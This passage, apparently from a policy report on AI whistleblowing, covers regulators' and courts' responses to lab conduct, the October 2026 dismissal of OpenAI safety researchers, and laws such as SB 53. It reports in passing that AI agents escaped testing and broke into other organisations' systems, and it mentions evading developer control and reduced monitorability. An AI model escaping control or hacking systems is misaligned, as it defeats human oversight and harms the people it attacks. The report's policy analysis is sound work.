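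OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. But this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which depends only on what OpenAI said and did.

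The suit also shows the limits of the 2025 agreements. When the agents escaped, the Foundation controlled the company, its directors had a duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, and the committee could demand precautions. OpenAI had kept most of its governance promises, but its agents still attacked another company. The agreements left OpenAI to decide how to test its models, and Bonta is now asking a court to restrict that testing.

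### The sale of .org

In 2020 another attorney general of California, Xavier Becerra, helped stop a deal completely. In November 2019 the Internet Society, an American nonprofit, had agreed to sell the registry that runs the .org domain to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. Millions of charities and campaign groups use .org addresses. Many of them feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in to governments that wanted to silence its customers.

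The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain name system. Hundreds of organisations signed a letter opposing the sale, and protesters gathered outside ICANN's offices in Los Angeles. Most of the opponents were outsiders, but ICANN's first chair, Esther Dyson, and its first president, Mike Roberts, joined an effort to set up a cooperative that could run the registry instead.

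ICANN is a Californian charity, so Xavier Becerra, the state's attorney general, had authority over it. In January 2020 his office asked it for documents about the Internet Society's planned sale of the .org registry. On 15 April, days before ICANN's directors were due to decide whether to consent, he urged them to reject the sale and said he would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. They postponed their decision and refused consent on 30 April, giving several reasons, including the $360 million of debt that the registry would have had to carry. The Internet Society still ran the registry years later.

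The campaigners had pressed ICANN for five months to reject the sale, and it did so 15 days after Becerra's letter. This suggests that his letter was decisive, although he might never have looked at the sale without the protests. He also had an easier task than Bonta and Jennings. ICANN's directors could reject the sale without their own organisation losing any money, while OpenAI's directors had proposed the restructuring themselves and badly wanted it.

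### The National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun rights group, is a nonprofit that New York chartered in 1871. In April 2019 its president, Oliver North, pressed Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organisation since 1991, to resign over his spending. North also wanted an outside review of the NRA's huge legal bills. LaPierre told the board that North was trying to extort him. North did not serve a second term, and the directors re-elected LaPierre. Several directors who kept asking about the NRA's finances resigned that summer.

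New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was investigating by the end of that April. She sued in August 2020, alleging that LaPierre and other executives had spent millions of dollars of the NRA's money on themselves and their associates. The NRA tried to escape New York's oversight by filing for bankruptcy in Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the filing. In January 2024, three days before the trial was due to start, LaPierre announced he would resign. The jury found that he had misused the NRA's money and ordered him to repay more than $4 million. That July, the judge barred him from holding a paid position at the NRA for ten years.

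North and James complained about much the same conduct. North needed the support of a 76-seat board, many of whose members had been loyal to LaPierre for decades. James had to persuade a judge and jury, and she could compel witnesses to testify. North gave evidence at the trial. His failed challenge was still useful because it made the dispute public and left a record for her investigators.

James asked the court to dissolve the NRA, but the judge refused in 2022 because the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the organisation and its members, not the wider public. He later also declined to appoint an outside monitor. James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office, which let LaPierre's supporters present the case as a political attack. The jury's verdict largely rebuts that claim on the facts. But an attorney general who sympathised with the NRA might never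 have opened the case, and its dissident directors could not then have turned to anyone else with the same powers.

James's case was also slow. LaPierre stayed in charge for nearly five years after North challenged him, and during that time the NRA lost members and much of its income.

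## Complaints to other regulators

An attorney general can examine OpenAI's governance because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic, so their staff usually need a different regulator. Several agencies protect investors, consumers or patients, but each can act only on a possible breach of the laws it enforces. Former employees of Theranos, a blood-testing company, reported such a breach, and their complaints contributed to its collapse. When American and European authorities questioned Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, they were apparently reacting to hacks by AI agents, not to an insider's complaint.

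### From tip to reward at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes complaints through a programme that Congress created in 2010. Anyone can send a tip, whether or not they work for the company. They fill in a form and declare, under penalty of perjury, that it is true. They can stay anonymous, but must then act through a lawyer if they want a reward. Telling a journalist or another agency is not enough, and the SEC must also receive the information directly, according to its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

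SEC staff then decide which tips deserve more work. A tip has a better chance if it names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to documents the public hasn't seen. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of them.

The staff also have to decide whether a tip falls within the agency's powers. The SEC enforces the federal securities laws, which cover fraud, insider trading and misleading statements to investors, among other things. Many of these laws also apply to private companies that sell shares, so an AI lab can face a complaint even if it isn't listed on a stock exchange. A researcher who reports only that a model is dangerous has not described a securities violation, but may have done so if the tip also says the company told investors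 the model was safe and encloses a memo to the contrary. The SEC can refer complaints outside its powers to another agency.

If a tip passes these tests, investigators can demand documents and testimony. The SEC generally refuses to confirm that an investigation exists, so the whistleblower may hear nothing for years. Many companies settle. If a company doesn't, the SEC can sue for penalties, the return of profits and an order to stop the violation.

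The whistleblower can claim a reward if the penalties and repayments exceed $1 million and the information was new to the SEC and contributed to the case. The SEC posts a notice of each case above $1 million, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply. The reward is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. It comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' payments, so it does not reduce what injured investors get back. Directors and officers often cannot claim for things they learned from other people at the company, which excludes some of the insiders who know most.

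In the year to September 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The amounts vary so much because a few large cases account for most of the money. One whistleblower in 2025 had identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time, but received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

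### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of breaking the rule.

The whistleblowers, who did not make their names public, wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to seek the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. They asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI agreement with a confidentiality clause, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former staff that they were free to report violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right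 to make such disclosures.

The complaint had good precedents. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle a case about the wording of its confidentiality statements, although the SEC knew of no one who had been kept from reporting by that wording. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI therefore could not have defended itself simply by showing that it was private or had never enforced its terms.

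More than two years later, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint, and nobody outside the SEC can tell whether the complaint had any effect. The SEC may have investigated in private and closed the case, or it may still be investigating. It may also have seen little reason to pursue the terms, because press reports in May 2024 had already led OpenAI to begin withdrawing them within six days.

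The whistleblowers probably weren't hoping for a large reward, since KBR and Monolith paid far less than the $1 million threshold. The SEC has occasionally imposed much bigger fines under the rule, including $18 million on a J.P. Morgan subsidiary in January 2024, but that case concerned agreements with hundreds of clients.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, found its machines often gave unreliable results, and both left in 2014. That March, Shultz wrote to New York's health department under a false name about how the company handled proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyse standard samples so that regulators can compare their accuracy. An official told him the practices he described would break the rules, but no public action followed that year.

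In September 2015 Cheung complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived at Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, later that month. An inspection in 2013 had missed the problem, partly because Theranos had not shown the inspector the room where it kept its own machines, but Cheung could tell the agency what to look for.

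Both former employees had also been talking to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, who published his first article about Theranos on 15 October. In January 2016 the agency told the company that one of its faults put patients in immediate danger. Theranos later cancelled two years of results from its own machines. In July the agency decided to revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories that autumn and dissolved in 2018.

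Cheung's complaint probably prompted the inspection, since the inspectors arrived before the first article appeared. Press coverage did more to alarm investors and business partners, who had relied on the company's word. The complaint and the coverage helped each other, because the inspectors' findings confirmed Carreyrou's reporting and Theranos could no longer dismiss it as gossip from disgruntled staff.

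The laboratory regulator had powers that no US agency has over AI developers. Federal law required medical laboratories to hold a certificate and meet accuracy standards, and it let inspectors examine their work. The agency could act without proving that Holmes had lied or that a particular patient had died. AI developers need no comparable certificate that a regulator could revoke.

In January 2022 a jury also convicted Holmes of criminal charges of defrauding investors, but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. An insider worried about public safety may therefore find that the strongest case against an executive is about what the executive told investors.

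### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In 2021, Frances Haugen's lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints comparing Facebook's internal research with its public statements. They argued that the company had misled investors about matters such as harm to teenagers on Instagram and the spread of misinformation. Facebook said that the press had misrepresented its research.

The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on Haugen's documents on 13 September. Two weeks later, Facebook suspended its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen appeared on television on 3 October and before a Senate committee on 5 October. Five years later, the SEC has not announced a case against Facebook based on her complaints.

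Facebook had still not launched the children's product a year after suspending it, although nobody could have forced it to keep its word. Shareholders also sued over the alleged deception, so the documents supported formal action even though the SEC took none in public. Haugen's complaints were harder to prove than Cheung's because the SEC would have had to show that the internal research mattered to reasonable investors, not only to parents.

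An earlier disclosure about Facebook led to large penalties. In 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told the press how the firm had harvested data from some 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* credits him with triggering a series of federal inquiries. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and $100 million to the SEC. The FTC had a strong case because Facebook had already promised to protect users' privacy in a 2012 settlement with the agency. Wylie's evidence bore on that promise, whereas Haugen's lawyers had to persuade the SEC that research on teenagers' wellbeing mattered to investors.

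### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC also planned to question METR, a research group that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

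Reports differ on when the investigation began. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it predated OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in on 21 July, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates it to the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say only that the agency launched it earlier in the year. A senior official quoted in the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already concerned about the companies and that the attack on Hugging Face made the matter more urgent, which partly reconciles these accounts. None of the reports mentions an insider's complaint, though the FTC could have received one without saying so.

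The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It would have a fairly ordinary deception case if a lab had told customers that it tested its agents securely while its staff knew it did not. Current and former employees would be valuable witnesses because they could tell the agency which emails and test records to ask for.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It more often negotiates an order that may require new safeguards and outside audits, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. These orders have typically lasted 20 years, far longer than most promises companies make to their staff. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

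An investigation can also continue for years without a public result. In 2023, the FTC began examining whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law, and Claims Journal (2025) described the inquiry as still under way more than two years later.

Politics may affect what the FTC does with evidence from insiders. Ferguson has accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials dealing with AI. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received similar demands. Anthropic, which had already fought the administration over military contracts, had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. The administration may have good reasons to question Anthropic, but an employee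 who reports a safety problem cannot be sure that officials will use the information mainly to improve safety.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI plainly followed public incidents: the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. Both companies gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. The office found the documents insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

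By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so its handling of the two labs will show other companies how strictly it intends to use them.

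Under the AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must evaluate and limit the dangers, but the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the law because they happened during testing. This objection is serious, because the Act generally does not cover testing before a model goes on the market. However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest at the stage when these agents escaped, and the same exemption would apply if an employee reported careless testing.

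Employees can report possible breaches of the Act directly to the AI Office, which opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A scientific panel can also alert the office to dangerous models. The office decides whether to pursue a report, so an insider who uses the channel has no more control over what happens next than someone who writes to the SEC.

### What thirty whistleblowers did

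Most of what the public knows about whistleblowing comes from a few famous cases. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to study well-known cases more systematically. They drew 30 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news articles and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how the person reported it.

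| What they found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| They first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it | At least 67% |
| They made their first report to someone outside | 50% |
| They made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| They had moral motives, at least in part | At least 87% |
| They had financial motives | 27% |
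| They doubted that anyone would act on a report | 40–83% |
| They suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Their careers suffered | 43–57% |
| They sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges allow for missing information. The lower figure applies if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the higher if all of them did.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated whistleblower office for AI. It would pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties would have to exceed what a company gained by breaking the law. Employers could not lawfully retaliate, and people who received threats of violence could enter witness protection. The office would accept anonymous tips, protect its computers against intruders and have enough staff to read everything it received. It would also publicise its work, build trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who were unsure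 whether to report.

The SEC's experience supports the recommendation about staff, since the agency receives tens of thousands of tips a year and only a small fraction can be useful. The study's evidence for rewards is less direct. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used procedures that could have led to a reward, so the researchers rely mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than the SEC's 30% because they may be giving up very well-paid careers. That is reasonable, though Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity with no prospect of a reward.

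A more serious limit, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. It therefore can't show how often reports fail, or what distinguishes a whistleblower from a colleague who stayed silent. It also favours famous people, who are less likely to have been anonymous, and 30 cases are too few for precise estimates. The high rate of moral motives is more credible because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could claim large rewards, also found that integrity and altruism mattered.

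### When no rule forbids the danger

A whistleblower office needs a law to enforce. Beri and Baker have in mind regulations on AI developers, export controls on AI chips and possible international agreements. An employee who knew of chip smuggling would already have a clear violation to report. But no US law sets a maximum pace for AI development, so no agency could have fined Anthropic for the race that Jacob Coxon objected to, or paid him a share of the fine.

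An insider in this position can look for a false statement about the danger, because the SEC and the FTC can punish deception even where the risky conduct is lawful. But a company can avoid such a charge by disclosing the danger without reducing it. Investors who have read the warning about catastrophe in Anthropic's share prospectus, for example, will struggle to argue that the company hid the risk.

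The FTC could also challenge dangerous AI development as an unfair practice. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. People cannot avoid an AI system that escapes human control, so the dispute would be over how likely the injury is. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a significant risk of concrete harm could be enough but ruled out speculative harms. A researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction would be much harder to fit into that test than a successful hack, which is concrete.

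Legislators can deal with part of this problem by imposing a broad duty instead of listing every danger. Under the EU's AI Act, an employee could report that a company had failed to assess a serious risk, without having to prove that the harm would happen. A California law passed in 2025 instead lets the state fine a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety plan. But the developer writes the plan, so it can avoid precise commitments.

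Regulators can also collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can require companies to answer questions for a study of their industry, and it usually publishes a report. Insiders could help it ask better questions and recognise evasive answers. But a study can take years, and Congress would still have to write a rule.

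## What objecting costs, and what the law protects

An employer can dismiss an insider on the day they complain, while a regulator's reward, if any, may come years later. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without having to explain why. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026 and has given the public only a general explanation.

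### What each route can cost

A staff letter is usually the least risky way to object. Google could hardly have fired all 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter, though protest organisers take a bigger risk than people who only sign.

An employee who resigns publicly gives up their salary and any shares that have not yet vested. Technology companies commonly grant shares that vest over about four years, so a researcher who leaves after two may lose half the grant. A dismissed employee also loses unvested shares, and cannot choose when to leave. Vested shares are safer, unless the contract lets the company cancel them. OpenAI's contracts did, and the company used that power to enforce non-disparagement agreements.

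Insiders who talk to the press can also face legal threats. Theranos accused Tyler Shultz of giving its trade secrets to The Wall Street Journal, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, although the company never sued him. People who sue need money from the start and may face a countersuit, as Elon Musk did. A complaint to an agency carries little risk if the employer never learns who sent it, but sometimes so few people know the facts in it that the employer can work out who did.

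Directors risk less. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board, but neither depended on the company for a living.

Dismissal is especially risky for staff on work visas. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which ties skilled workers to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the United States. Signing a letter may therefore be much riskier for that engineer than for a colleague who doesn't need a visa.

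The effect on future job prospects is harder to predict. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in public and joined Anthropic within weeks, because rival labs wanted people with his skills. Those labs may be less willing to hire a researcher whose employer has accused them of leaking.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which was later popularised by "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

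The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It said its work depended on a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

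#### The researchers' accounts

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He received no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. He wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

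Wang said the company had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it afterwards. The department had not done so, and the executive's messages still appeared among her own. When she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety and security committee and two other groups that advise the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds context to these accounts. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while Korbak worked on the investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and coordinated his work with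 directors and senior executives.

They also denied a rumour that they were the source of a September article in The Information about techniques that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. Colleagues were apparently also discussing a board-level memo that the three had supposedly shared, but nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

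The letter ended by recommending that OpenAI give outside evaluators the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo, saying the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

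#### What remains undisclosed

The two sides disagree less about events than their statements suggest. Wang opened the email, Balesni shared documents with outsiders, and Korbak talked to METR. They dispute whether company policy allowed these actions and whether they were the real reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers violated or what information they mishandled. It may have good reasons, since describing the information could spread it further, and detailed accusations against named people could lead to a defamation suit. But its statements are hard to reconcile. Forlini reported that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, whereas NPR reported the company's claim that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator. That claim implies that this work was part of the problem.

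The researchers' version is also incomplete. They know what their managers told them, but not everything the investigation found, and they have an interest in showing that they followed the rules. OpenAI says they violated its policies more than once, but Wang's account covers only one incident. METR declined to comment.

The dismissal was awkwardly timed for OpenAI because, as Koch and his co-authors pointed out, Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks earlier. The timing does not establish a motive, since a company can welcome evaluators and still dismiss someone for giving them the wrong document.

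In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, and had earlier been warned for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's evidence in these cases, which may be otherwise unrelated.

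The lawsuit California filed in November over the break-in could reveal more. The state's lawyers have reason to request records of the investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on, and either man could be a witness.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals can discourage cautious employees from talking to evaluators. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe.

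### Timnit Gebru and the sit-ins at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. The risks it described included environmental harm and the biases that models absorb from their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Google also objected to an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues.

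More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but Google did not reverse the decision. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It also promised new procedures for sensitive departures. The paper appeared that March and became one of the best known in its field. Gebru founded an independent research institute later that year.

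Google and OpenAI both cited a breach of confidentiality as a reason for dismissing a safety or ethics researcher. Gebru's case is easier to judge because the paper and her email to colleagues became public, so readers could decide whether the paper deserved to be withdrawn. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine what Korbak told METR.

Google's dismissals in April 2024 were less ambiguous. On 16 April employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action by employees.

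They had a difficult legal case. US labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it generally does not protect people who occupy their employer's premises, and how a customer uses a product may not count as a working condition. In 2018 Google had let 20,000 employees walk out over sexual harassment, but those employees were protesting about their own workplace, and there were far too many of them to fire.

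### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only when government employees make them. In the private sector, Congress has mostly protected reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on shareholders. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an important exception.

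AI researchers often object to conduct that is dangerous but lawful. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter raised this problem in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, give the example of an OpenAI employee who realised before July 2026 that agents might escape from the company's tests. If that employee had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing them.

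Employees who report a danger can sometimes point to a law their employer might be breaking. A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, his concerns covered discriminatory bias as well as safety. Discrimination is often illegal, so existing law may cover that part of his complaint more easily.

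### California's SB 53

California was the first state to address this gap specifically for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

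#### Who can report what

All employees are protected when they report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. This covers telling the authorities that their company has broken its published safety plan or made a materially false statement about it. Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide.

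Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. This is a serious omission, because labs often hire contractors to test their models. Outside evaluators have no protection either, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, had recommended safe harbours for them.

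#### Which dangers qualify

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

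- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is a demanding standard for someone whose job may depend on meeting it. Few engineers could say whether a faulty test environment threatened 50 people or five. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, however much damage it does, unless the model also evades control. New York's law, by contrast, protects reports of a substantial danger to even one person.

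#### Recipients and remedies

Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not list that office as a recipient of employees' reports. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so a protected report may achieve nothing.

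Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and report the disclosures to their directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause, a stricter standard, to sue over retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

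A dismissed employee can ask a court for damages or an order against the employer. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees, who can seldom prove what their managers were thinking. The state can also fine the employer, but only up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

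The three OpenAI researchers would have trouble using these rules. At least two of them were probably covered employees, but the rules don't protect disclosures to METR. Balesni's discussions with executives and directors might be protected if he warned them of a catastrophic risk. He would then have to connect those discussions to his dismissal, and OpenAI would reply that it had dismissed him for mishandling information.

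From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of reports from covered employees. The summary may give the first indication of how many people have used the law.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which matters because, as the Institute for Law & AI observes, spouses often both work in the industry. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

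The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They can use the employer's internal channel or go straight to a public authority, including the EU's AI Office. If the employer then penalizes them, it has to prove that it did so for reasons other than the report. National laws put these rules into effect, so the penalties for retaliation differ between countries.

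The directive does not cover every danger, because an employee must have a possible breach of the law to report. The AI Act's broad duty to assess risks makes one easier to find. An employee who reasonably believed that the Act's research exemption did not cover careless testing should keep their protection even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

Geography is a bigger limitation at the leading labs. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but a European employment law would probably not protect them if their American employer dismissed them for it.

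### The federal proposal

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced on 15 May, would protect current and former employees nationwide. It would cover reports that a company has broken the law or has not responded to a substantial danger from AI to national security or to people's health or safety, according to Senator Chris Coons's office in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Unlike SB 53, it sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

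An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then seek reinstatement, double back pay and compensation in federal court. According to the National Whistleblower Center, employers could not make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration. These remedies would deter retaliation much more than a $10,000 fine, though an AI researcher who is dismissed may lose shares worth more than their salary.

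Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found gaps in the bill too. It could leave out evaluators whom a lab hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

The bill is not law. The Senate committee that received it had taken no action by June 2026, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the online bill tracker Legisletter. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical rules, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

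### One concern, four recipients

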